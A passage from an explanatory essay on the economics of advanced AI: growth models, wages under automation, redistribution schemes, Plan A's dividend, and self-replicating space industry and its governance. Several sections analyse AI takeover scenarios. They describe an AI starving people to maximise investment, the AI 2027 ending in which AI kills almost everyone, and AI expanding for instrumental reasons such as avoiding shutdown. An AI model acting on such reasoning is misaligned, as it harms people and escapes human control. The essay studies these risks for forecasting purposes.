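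Raw materials also look less restrictive than people often assume. Natural resources account for under 5% of income, and the share isn't clearly rising. If it stayed at 5% while machines took over all work, Trammell and Korinek's formula would put growth at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times today. Technology that improved by 1% a year would then allow growth of 20%. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to their model, output eventually stagnates. They let automation advance but leave out other technological progress, so capital runs into diminishing returns. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but only the first assumes that people keep finding ways to get more out of the same resources.

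The resource share could also rise. Energy and materials are hard to replace in the short run, and they may have stayed cheap only because technology kept making better use of them. In a sudden boom, demand could grow faster than those improvements.

Construction times could also limit growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists point out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth and that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence about a new kind of technology, since the sharp acceleration of growth in the Industrial Revolution had no precedent either. Construction times are a stronger objection. Robots might eventually put up factories in weeks, but people would first have to build the factories that make the robots, using existing power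 grids and under existing laws.

Weak demand could also slow growth. If AI displaces workers, they may spend less, so companies sell less and invest less. This feedback, which Korinek and colleagues leave out of their model, could deepen a recession during the transition. But wages aren't the only possible source of demand. Owners of capital could spend more, governments could give people money, and companies could buy machines to make more machines. It is less clear whether owners would keep investing over half of output, as they do in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

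So far, economic growth shows little sign of accelerating. In 2025, Trammell and Korinek found that growth was not rising and that capital and labour still complemented each other. But they point out that economic statistics might change very little before automated research triggered a boom. The lack of acceleration is therefore stronger evidence against a boom already under way than against one in the 2030s.

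### More prosperity, less GDP growth

GDP could be hard to predict even with perfect foresight about technology. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that people may be much better off in a future where GDP grows more slowly.

Real GDP growth is roughly an average of how fast the quantities of different goods grow, weighted by how much people spend on each. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, so when food output grows by 5% a year, GDP does too. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by only 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and can now enjoy music too. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a larger share of their money on music. Once music takes 80% of spending, GDP growth is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%, and it eventually approaches 1%.

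Measured GDP also depends on the order of events. If the quartets later disappeared, people would eat the same amount of food as if nobody had ever invented quartets. Yet measured GDP would be lower, because it would have grown more slowly while the quartets existed and then fallen when they disappeared.

If AI keeps inventing things, it might make today's goods almost free while people's spending moves to newer goods that are still scarce. GDP growth could then stay moderate even though the changes would be large. Similarly, anyone can already make as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but this hardly affects GDP because people spend their money on new books.

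The opposite can happen too. If people spent most of their income on things that machines cannot multiply, such as natural beaches or attention from another human, GDP would grow more slowly. A government could raise growth by banning people from renting beaches or hiring each other, but that would make people worse off.

Trammell's argument is about using GDP to compare possible futures with different technologies. It weakens some numerical comparisons between scenarios, including those in the table, because most growth models treat output as one kind of good. He doesn't deny that GDP is useful. Richer countries are generally better places to live, and people today are better off than when GDP was lower.

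His own guesses are extremely wide. He gives about a 1 in 3 chance that something scarce permanently limits GDP before growth has risen tenfold. He also thinks full automation could eventually make growth a million or more times as fast as today, partly because some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and he sees no physical reason why machines could not reproduce at least as fast. He thinks it about as likely as not that peak growth will be no more than ten times today's rate. He also finds it plausible that regulation and slow adoption could delay much of the acceleration for two or three decades, until about 2050.

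### What if people no longer control the output?

The growth models mostly assume that output benefits people. In a footnote, Sytsma acknowledges that this assumption fails if AI agents have conflicting interests or keep the returns from their own work. The simulations could then produce the same growth figures without people benefiting from the growth.

The formula sA − d shows why. Growth is fastest when s is 1, meaning all output goes into new machines and none is consumed. With Korinek and Suh's values, the economy would then grow by 40% a year, compared with 18% in their AGI scenarios, where growth is slower because people consume 44% of output. An AI that cared only about expanding its industry would have a reason to cut human consumption to zero. GDP could rise rapidly while people starved, because it includes investment as well as consumption.

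Trammell and Korinek describe human extinction as the most extreme economic outcome because all economic activity would end. That would be true of a disaster that destroyed both people and machines, but an AI takeover might not end economic activity. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the robot economy keeps growing after the AI has killed almost everyone.

Growth figures would also not show the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose people consume 75% of output at first, their consumption grows by 5% a year and output grows by 18%. After 25 years they consume more than three times as much as before, but their share of output has fallen to about 4%. If their consumption instead shrank by 10% a year, they would consume about 7% of what they did at first, even though the economy would be 63 times as large.

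Separate statistics on human consumption would distinguish these cases, but perhaps only after a long delay. A country that invests heavily may consume little today because its people expect to benefit later. An economy that no longer serves people could look much the same for years, especially if the AI systems running it also produced the forecasts of when the benefits would arrive.

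## What happens to jobs, wages and the ownership of wealth?

Most people get their share of an economy's output by working, or by living with someone who works. Automation raises output, so there is more to share, but it also takes over tasks that employers used to pay people to do.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. This labour share of 60% is about the American figure today. Automation then raises output tenfold, to 1,000, while the labour share falls to 5%. Workers as a group now get 50 units, a sixth less than before, and owners of capital get 950 instead of 40. If the labour share had fallen only to 10%, workers would have received 100 units and been better off. The effect on each worker also depends on how many still have jobs. If a fifth of the workers kept their jobs and split the 50 units equally, each would earn about four times their old pay,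 and the others would earn nothing.

### Why wages can rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model of automation, output needs every kind of task, so whatever is scarce earns the most. With their values and one unit of labour, output is

Y = 0.5 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²)

In the table, b is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of capital. The wage is what one more unit of labour would add to output. Once machines can do every task, people and machines compete for the same tasks, and output is 0.5 × (K + 1). The first row is the starting point in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and the other rows apply their formulas to different combinations of automation and capital.

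| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 82% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.51 | 18% |
| 82% | 20 | 7.6 | 3.72 | 49% |
| 100% | 20 | 10.5 | 0.50 | 5% |

In the second row, automation has advanced but the number of machines hasn't grown. Displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, and the wage falls by nearly two thirds even though machines still can't do everything. In the third row, investment has made machines plentiful, but production still depends on the few tasks that only people can do, so the wage is more than twice its starting level. In the last row, no task requires people, so a worker earns only what an equivalent machine would earn, however rich the economy is.

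Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh conclude that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. With their parameter values, and assuming there are always harder tasks left for people, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% a year wages collapse to the machine's level and stay there. These thresholds depend on uncertain inputs, such as how much output a machine produces, so they are no guide to policy. But they show that the speed of automation can matter as much as how far it eventually goes.

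*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* compares this with earlier history. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and labour was plentiful, so most people earned barely enough to live on. Industrial growth made labour the scarce input, and average wages rose about 20-fold. In this account, wages are high because labour is scarce, and machines that can replace people would end that scarcity.

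### Four paths for wages

In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow almost as fast as output, at about 2% a year, and the labour share declines only slightly.

If it takes 20 years for machines to be able to do every task, wages rise a little at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In both cases wages end up at roughly a third of their starting level and stop growing, while output goes on to double about every four years.

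The fourth path starts with a burst of automation, such as AI suddenly learning to do most office work, but many of the remaining tasks are much harder to automate. Wages collapse here too. Investment then catches up, labour becomes scarce again around the ninth year, and wages start to rise with output. A fall in wages would therefore not prove that human work had permanently lost its value. But workers would go about nine years without a decent wage, and during that time they could not know whether they were on this path or one of the AGI paths.

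Two changes to the model alter these results a lot. If machines also automate research, better technology makes all work more productive, including human work, and wages can grow very fast even after a collapse, though the labour share still falls. If production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, the outlook gets worse. When that resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but do not model them together, so it isn't clear which would have the larger effect.

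In another version of the model, workers have different skills, and machines overtake some of them sooner than others. A shrinking group of superstars could then earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work. The superstars' earnings might keep average wages looking healthy for years.

### Office workers and electricians in 2030

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios by Korinek and colleagues extend only to 2030, but they include the difficulty of changing jobs. In these scenarios, AI affects cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work). People who lose these jobs must search for others, often in fields they have no training for, and employers are slow to cut pay. The last column of the table shows the model's predictions based on a survey of American adults.

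| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% | 57% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, relative to no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | +0.6% |
| Pay in other jobs, relative to no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.4% |
| Number of cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% | −4.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |
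| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Electricians, builders and other manual workers do very well, because the economy needs more of their work and AI cannot do it. Their gains almost exactly offset the losses of cognitive workers, so total wages are about the same as without AI. All the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher than it would be without AI.

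The manual workers' gains depend on the model leaving out rapid progress in robotics. If capable robots arrived in the 2030s, what Korinek and Suh describe could happen to these workers too, after it happened to office workers.

The unemployment figure depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If employers could cut pay at once, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed in the extreme scenario, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay hardly moved, 24% would be unemployed. The model is therefore better evidence that cognitive workers would lose a lot of income than that many of them would be unemployed.

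In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would fully compensate cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Compensation would be harder if AI replaced people just as readily but was less productive. In one such case, where capital is also scarce, output is 7.2% higher than without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. Less productive automation could therefore cause worse political conflict than very productive automation.

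Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults for Korinek and colleagues in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. They also thought someone displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, versus about three months for a normal job search. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half. Respondents did not forecast wages or unemployment, so the last column of the table reflects the model's assumptions as well as public opinion.

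### What employment data showed by 2026

The evidence so far fits more than one scenario. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, but mostly for a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that people were using it for only about 10% of the work it could affect. They describe its effects on the overall job market as relatively muted, even though its use has grown quickly. They describe the evidence on starting pay in exposed occupations as mixed.

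Some evidence suggests that AI could add jobs. Firms that spend on AI also tend to hire, according to research discussed in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economic effects of AI. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard reply that this doesn't show that AI leads to hiring, because growing firms may buy AI along with many other things.

National statistics would probably show little disruption at this point in any of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, because all three start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. The lack of disruption is good evidence that a collapse hasn't already happened, but it is weak evidence about 2030 and even weaker evidence about 2050.

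### Work that people keep for themselves

A society may prefer to reserve some jobs for humans even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when full automation is possible.

In the economy whose output rose tenfold, total wages would match their old level if people spent just 6% of all income on human work. But owners of capital would have most of the income, so many of the remaining workers might depend on what a fairly small group of rich people wanted from other humans, such as live music, childcare or deference.

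Such jobs may also not last. If AI judges were much fairer than human ones, defendants could reasonably ask why a person should decide their case. And if a robot priest were indistinguishable from a human one, people who wanted a human priest couldn't be sure they had one. Legal protection might work better for judges and lawmakers, whose jobs exist partly so that citizens can govern themselves, than for jobs where people mainly want a good result.

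A government could also hold back automation in general. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that tries to maximize wage growth in the 20-year AGI scenario. It starts slowing automation after year 14, and wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced. If the only aim were to give people an income, automating and sharing the proceeds would sacrifice far less output.

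### Who receives the income from machines?

Without a change in policy, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, the companies that run them and the land and resources they use. Many people own very little of any of these.

The state could tax this income, but it would need a different tax system. According to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a RAND working paper, 84% of American federal revenue comes from labour. If the government in the tenfold example taxed only wages, at 25%, its revenue would fall from 15 units to 12.5 just as many people needed support. A 10% tax on capital income would raise 95 units. The paper also warns that AI sold at cost could cause deflation, which would make government debt harder to repay because prices and incomes would fall while the debt stayed the same.

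Epoch AI compares how much control citizens would get under three ways of sharing the returns. A universal basic income pays people cash and leaves ownership as it is. A sovereign wealth fund owns assets on behalf of the public. Universal basic capital gives each citizen assets of their own. The last two always give citizens more control than a basic income does. A fund that answers to voters and uses its shareholder rights aggressively could have more influence over companies than millions of people with a few shares each, especially if those shares carry no votes.

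Each design can fail. A future government could raid a fund or use it to reward supporters. People who own shares individually could sell them cheaply in a bad year and have nothing left when the returns arrive. A law against selling would prevent this, but it would make the shares feel less like property.

National schemes also leave out most of the world. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend because machines may become cheaper than even the lowest-paid workers. Companies could then move production back to rich countries, and poorer countries would lose the export jobs that many have relied on to develop. Their governments often have little money for large support programmes, and they could not tax AI profits made elsewhere.

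### Plan A's dividend

Plan A combines almost complete automation with a very large payment to everyone. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Countries limit growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for computing power, and the proceeds fund a citizens' dividend. AI Futures Project predicts that these effects would follow if governments adopted the plan.

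*Introducing Plan A* puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Most goods become extremely cheap in the scenario, so the plan ties the payment to computing power and the dollar amounts are "extreme-deflation-adjusted". Such an adjustment would normally mean that $1.6 million in 2035 buys what $1.6 million buys today.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario. Over two years the dividend rises 64-fold, but an economy that doubles once a year only quadruples, so the dividend's share of output would have to rise sixteenfold. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 340 million Americans would also cost about $540 trillion a year, around 18 times US output in 2025.

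One possible explanation is that the adjusted figures mostly track the amount of computing power behind each payment. Computing power could grow much faster than the supply of homes or meals, so 64 times as much of it would not make people 64 times better off. In a footnote to the plan, which a reader quotes below AI Futures Project's announcement, average real wealth rises about 200-fold over the decade. That is about 70% a year, which fits the limit on growth much better. The 200-fold figure assumes that the dividend spreads the gains to nearly everyone.

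People could live well without jobs even if the 2035 payment were a tenth as large, because it would still be $160,000 per person, including children. The exact size of the payment matters less than the fact that a typical family would get nearly all its income from a single programme, which governments could change.

### Income without bargaining power

A dividend may be less secure than a wage of the same size, because people who live on it cannot strike if it is cut. This is the best argument for preserving some human jobs even when it would be cheaper to pay people not to work.

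Epoch AI considers an unusual substitute, in which citizens own valuable equipment fitted with "kill switches". Owners who could shut down their equipment would have some of the leverage of workers on strike. This would work only if the economy could not easily replace the equipment and nobody could force the owners to give up their switches. The switches would also let a small group of owners cause a lot of damage.

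Under broad human control, redistribution is a political choice. An economy that had grown tenfold could pay every worker's old wage with 6% of its output, so voters would not have to choose between decent incomes and growth. They would still have to overcome opposition from owners who had become much richer and could spend more on politics. A fund or dividend would probably be easier to set up while employers and governments still need people's work.

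If a few people control the AI, everyone else's income depends on their goodwill. AI Futures Project expects power to end up with a tiny group if companies keep racing and manage to align their systems. Such a group could afford to be generous. If output rose 200-fold, paying everyone's old wages would take only 0.3% of it. But nobody outside the group could prevent it from stopping the payments or limiting them to people who stayed out of politics.

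If humans lose control of AI, even the owners may lose their wealth. A share in a company is valuable because courts, registries and police enforce the owner's claim. If AI systems ran these institutions and humans could no longer correct them, property rights would hold only as far as the systems upheld them. The same applies to a dividend after a handover that people cannot reverse. If control were lost gradually, the payments might continue for years, so receiving them would not show that people could still enforce their claims.

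## How far could expansion into space get by 2050, and who would own it?

Nobody yet owns most of the sunlight, metal and rock that an automated industry could use, because nearly all of it is in space. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. A country or company that collected even a small part of that light could outgrow every economy on Earth.

Distance heavily limits what anyone could do in space by 2050. Rockets can already supply machines in orbit and on the Moon. Industry across the solar system would have to build most of its equipment from local material. Probes to other stars cannot travel faster than light, so one launched at the start of 2040 could be at most ten light-years away at the start of 2050. At half the speed of light, it would reach the nearest star in 2048, and news of its arrival would not reach Earth until 2052. Early launches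 could still matter for ownership, because nobody can overtake a probe that left first at close to the speed of light.

### Data centres in orbit

In 2026, the plans closest to being carried out were for orbital data centres, which are satellites full of AI chips. Sunlight in orbit is stronger than on the ground and almost constant, so energy could be cheaper there. In Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, the researcher Avi Parrack says the idea depends on Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, bringing launch costs down towards $100 per kilogram or below. Putting 100,000 tonnes into orbit would cost $10 billion at $100 per kilogram, compared with $100 billion at $1,000 per kilogram. It would take 1,000 flights carrying 100 tonnes each.

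Investors are already funding orbital computing. The start-up Starcloud raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, according to *Forecast 2050*, Murphy's interview with its founder, Philip Johnston. Google has a research project on machine learning in orbit. The funding shows that investors think orbital computing could be profitable, but it doesn't show that computing in orbit is cheaper than on the ground.

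Cooling data centres in orbit seems easier than people might expect. There is no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A panel at about room temperature radiates some 460 watts per square metre from each side. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore need about 110,000 square metres of radiator, and nearly three times that area of solar panels. Repairs are a harder problem, and so is the risk that an attack on one satellite would scatter debris into others.

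Robots in space are still far from building anything on their own. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* reports that Stanford researchers first used machine learning on robots aboard the International Space Station in 2025, which helped the robots plan their movements 50–60% faster. An orbital data centre can grow only as fast as rockets deliver its parts, so much faster growth would require machines that build more machines.

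### Industry that copies itself

A self-replicating industry would make more of its own equipment. Solar collectors power robots that dig up rock on the Moon, an asteroid or a planet. Furnaces and chemical plants separate the rock into metals, silicon and other materials. Workshops turn these into parts, and robots assemble the parts into more collectors, diggers, furnaces and workshops, which are then used to repeat the process. If the industry takes a year to make working equipment equal to its own mass, it doubles every year.

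If expansion into space starts with 100,000 tonnes of equipment, that mass would have to double about 52 times to match the mass of Mercury, about 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. This would take about 52 years at one doubling a year, or 26 years at two.

A useful swarm of solar collectors needs far less material. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, suggest mirrors made of film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. An iron film this thick surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury. A much smaller swarm, with about 450 million tonnes of film, could supply as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, if a third of the energy it collected were usable. The table shows how long each would take from the same start.

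| Doubling time | Power equal to the Earth's sunlight (12 doublings) | Complete thin-film swarm (42 doublings) | Equipment with the mass of Mercury (52 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 years | 21 years | 26 years |
| 1 year | 12 years | 42 years | 52 years |
| 4 years | 48 years | 168 years | 208 years |

Struts and engines would add weight, but even a swarm ten times as heavy would need only three or four more doublings. Imports from Earth could matter more. If computer chips and other parts making up 1% of the small swarm's mass had to come from Earth, rockets would have to lift 4.5 million tonnes, which would cost $450 billion even at $100 per kilogram. For a complete swarm, the industry would have to make almost everything itself.

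Estimates of the doubling time range from weeks to centuries. A probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel so slowly. The whole economy doubles about every four years in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, and about once a year under Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* contrasts cancer cures in 2035 with "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033". The scenario assumes that without a deal, AI would take over AI research in 2030. Reaching the mass of Mercury by 2033 from the same start would then require doubling every three weeks.

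The economic figures describe whole economies on Earth, where a factory can order parts from thousands of suppliers. An industry on the Moon would have no such suppliers at first, but it would also face no objections from neighbours. If it began in 2040, when superintelligence arrives in Plan A, and doubled every year, it would reach about 100 million tonnes by 2050. That would be huge by today's standards, but only about a quarter of the small swarm.

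### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out the best-known engineering case for going much further. They wanted to know why humans see no sign of aliens, so they asked how easily an advanced civilisation could spread. Their plan starts by dismantling Mercury, under five assumptions:

- The solar collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
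- A tenth of the available energy goes into throwing material off the planet.
- Turning that material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

Each new collector supplies power to lift more material. Under these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

Energy would hardly be a constraint. The first square kilometre of collector would receive about 9 gigawatts of sunlight, and the 300 megawatts of this that went into lifting rock could lift about a million tonnes a year. Half of that rock would make about 130 square kilometres of mirrors, even at half a millimetre thick, so a collector could lift enough material to replace itself in about three days. The five-year processing time is the main limit on speed, and doubling it would come close to doubling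 the total time.

The assumptions don't cover where the mines, launchers and refineries come from, though these would have to handle a million tonnes in the first year and then multiply as fast as the mirrors. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on the premise that machines can do any task people can, including building new factories, and argue that the details matter little as long as the loop works. That is reasonable for their question, because 31 years and 3,000 years are both very short compared with the age of the galaxy, but it makes the plan a poor guide to 2050. They also expected the necessary technology to arrive over "the next few millennia", and the 31 years begin only once it exists.

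Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* similarly complains that many people in the field have thought about how capable AI might become, but few have worked out how hard it would be to develop a Dyson sphere (structures that surround a star to collect its light) or a self-replicating probe. Armstrong and Sandberg did more of this work than most, but they mainly showed that known physics permits these machines, which leaves open how much research it would take to build them.

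### Six hours of sunlight

A complete swarm could then launch probes to other galaxies, each carrying a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg thought this size reasonable because an acorn weighing a gram can grow into an oak. Fixed launchers would accelerate the probes, so they would need fuel only for slowing down. A fusion-powered version launched at 80% of the speed of light would weigh 15 tonnes, nearly all of it for braking. Sending two of these to each of about 760 million reachable galaxies would use six hours of the Sun's output, after allowing for energy losses, which is the "six hours" in the paper's title.

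The result depends heavily on the machine weighing 30 grams. With a 500-tonne machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the same launches would take 11,400 years. They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assumed, it would be hard to get probes beyond the Milky Way's nearest neighbours.

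Sending a few probes to nearby stars would not require a complete swarm. Launching one 15-tonne probe at 80% of light speed would take about three years of humanity's current energy use, which the small swarm in the table could supply in about three hours. An industry that doubled every year from 2038 could therefore send its first probes around 2050, if the probe and the launcher had also been invented by then.

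### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, bars countries from claiming territory in space by declaring sovereignty, occupying it or using it. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. A government must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, and countries keep ownership of the objects they launch.

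The Outer Space Treaty does not clearly settle who owns extracted material. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own the resources they extract in space. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. The comparison works for a few tonnes of lunar ice but less well for a self-replicating industry, because a company that lawfully mined all of Mercury would own the whole planet's material without claiming any territory.

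Enforcement is weak too. The treaty created no court or inspectors, and a country can leave with one year's notice. Governments could agree on something stricter, as they have for the deep sea, where the International Seabed Authority licenses mining.

### How a lead could become permanent

On Earth, a country that falls behind can often catch up by copying the leader's technology. Copying would help less in space if the leader had already taken the best material. Suppose two rivals both double their space industry every year, and one starts two years earlier. The first stays four times as large until the accessible material runs out, and then has 80% of it. A difference in growth rates matters even more over time. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example in which the American economy grows 150% a year and the Chinese economy grows 100%. If they started level, the American economy would be nine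 times as large after ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor.

The essay *How to make the future better* warns that resources from the solar system, including perhaps a billion times more energy, could turn a temporary technological lead into "permanent material superiority". The United States may already be building such a lead. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. The first country to industrialise space would also get the best orbital slots, have more chances to improve its designs, and need to launch less from Earth.

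The leader in space might struggle to keep everyone else out, because rivals could jam or hack its satellites, blind them with lasers from the ground or attack its launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to exclude others and not use it, but a later government might choose differently.

The race might also end before space matters. In the forum discussion *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one participant describes how a country with existing space mines could quietly expand them while its rivals spent everything on survival, but thinks a much more intelligent AI on Earth might still defeat whoever controlled the swarm. Another suspects that growth on Earth alone could give one side a decisive advantage. Both routes seem possible, but quiet expansion in space would work only if rivals didn't notice or didn't respond, and large collectors and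 their waste heat would be hard to hide.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space so that no one forces civilisation onto a single path too early. Temporary rules could help where governments cannot wait. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* points to Intelsat, an American-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Other countries joined more readily because the first terms would expire. A temporary agreement on space mining could work the same way, but only if it limited how much anyone could take in the meantime.

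### Plan A's shares in the universe

The AI Futures Project put its rules for space in an epilogue and a supplement, the "Space Governance Plan", which it lists as speculative analysis. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group worried that auctions for galaxies would seem too weird to officials in Washington.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical post, describes the main ideas for dividing resources in space. People would receive claims to these resources and could trade them for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. One option would release 10% of the resources at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. Another would set aside 10% for people who behaved altruistically. Armstrong and Sandberg's largest estimate of reachable galaxies is about 4.1 billion, so dividing them equally among today's population would give each person about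 half a galaxy.

The post objects that the rich would buy up other people's claims and keep them forever. It argues that somebody with 1,000 galaxies would have the energy to live about 1,000 times as long as somebody with one, so the inequality would affect more than luxury. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to a few buyers. The post proposes banning the sale of claims to space, or leaving most of space unallocated and distributing it in later rounds. Readers reply that people could copy themselves to get more in each round, so the rules would have to count a person and their copies as one.

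It is less clear that most people would sell. A commenter below AI Futures Project's announcement doubts there would be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims, since even people with little interest in space might want to keep theirs. This objection and the first can't both be right about how many claims would be sold. A ban on sales would protect people from the first problem but also stop them from trading a distant galaxy for something they much prefer.

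A more basic doubt is whether ownership would mean anything. *On owning galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to expect property rights to survive superintelligence when humanity itself might not. A reply in the same discussion accepts that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, but argues that existing property could survive, because companies might align AI to follow a written specification without giving it a mission to redistribute all wealth. The division of space is therefore worth discussing, but only for futures in which people keep control or hand it to AI systems that respect their claims.

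### A free hand for dictators

If space were divided by country, and China and the United States promised not to interfere in each other's shares, a dictator could gain permanent power over far more people than have ever lived. The same could happen on a smaller scale if individuals founded colonies and wrote their laws.

Plan A's answer is a short list of universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture. In the discussion below the announcement, a defender suggests adding a right to leave. He compares the arrangement to religious toleration, which ended many wars even though each side thought the other's beliefs were terrible. He thinks the alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values win. He also expects strict settlers to change their beliefs within a few hundred or a few thousand years. His critic replies that settlers could tell their AI to keep them faithful, which would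 remove the usual way that dogmas fade.

The critic seems right that past cultural change is a poor guide if AI can stop it. The rules are also hard to define. One of the plan's authors replies that advanced AI may be able to work out the details, but concedes that making AI good enough at philosophy could be very difficult and that the group should have written about it more carefully. Besides a rule, a right to leave would require somebody to provide a ship and a place to go, and a ruler who let people learn that they could use them.

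Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers how anyone could enforce such rules. News of a crime in another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive, so punishment would come far too late. The supplement to Plan A suggests putting a superintelligent guard on every probe. In Forethought's version, the guard stays more powerful than anyone in the colony and stops residents from seizing other people's resources, creating vast suffering or building something that could destroy the universe. Residents otherwise govern themselves. The guard also copies itself onto every new probe that leaves the colony.

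This would stop a dictator from torturing people but not necessarily from ruling them. Stricter rules would protect residents better but leave them less freedom. Installing the guard would also be a deliberate handover of control that nobody could easily reverse. If every colony's guard had the same design, one bug could endanger them all at once, but using different designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the guard would enforce only its narrow rules. It suggests delaying expansion until people have carefully designed both the guard and the rules.

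### Who would hold back?

An AI that had taken over could probably expand fastest, because it would not have to share its output or ask anyone's permission. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, reinvesting everything would cut the doubling time from about four years to about two.

Such an AI could expand into space without valuing space itself, because more energy and material would usually help it prove theorems, make paperclips or protect itself from being switched off. Very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Expansion therefore depends more on having open-ended goals than on intelligence. The argument is weaker for an AI that has a limited goal it can finish or cares only about the near future, and an AI that simply carried out assigned tasks might never build a probe.

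Armstrong and Sandberg give reasons for expanding into space that apply to people too. Some groups would want to settle space, others to escape a government, and governments might go first to stop them. A civilisation might also expand to survive disasters or to prevent rivals from taking everything. Expansion would begin if even one group acted on such a motive, so a decision to hold back would have to bind everyone who could launch. That would be easiest for a single ruler or AI in charge of everything and hardest for many competing companies and countries. Under gradual disempowerment, those companies and countries might keep expanding even if hardly any human wanted it.

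Under broad human control, voters might have good reasons to wait. *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that almost every past society made serious moral errors, and that colonists could spread today's errors irreversibly throughout the universe. There may also be a practical reason, since Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computation if it waited for the universe to cool. This is a reason to save resources for later, but not necessarily to leave them unclaimed.

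The danger in waiting to expand into space is that somebody else leaves first. If everybody waited, very little would be lost. The expansion of the universe slowly carries galaxies out of reach, but by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, each year of delay would lose only about one of the 4.1 billion reachable galaxies.

Control would also matter to people who stayed on Earth. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block the sunlight that crops need. Leaving a gap for the Earth would give up only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so any government that answered to people would surely leave one. An AI that cared even slightly about humans probably would too, but one that did not care at all would have no reason to.

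## Whose values would shape culture and institutions?

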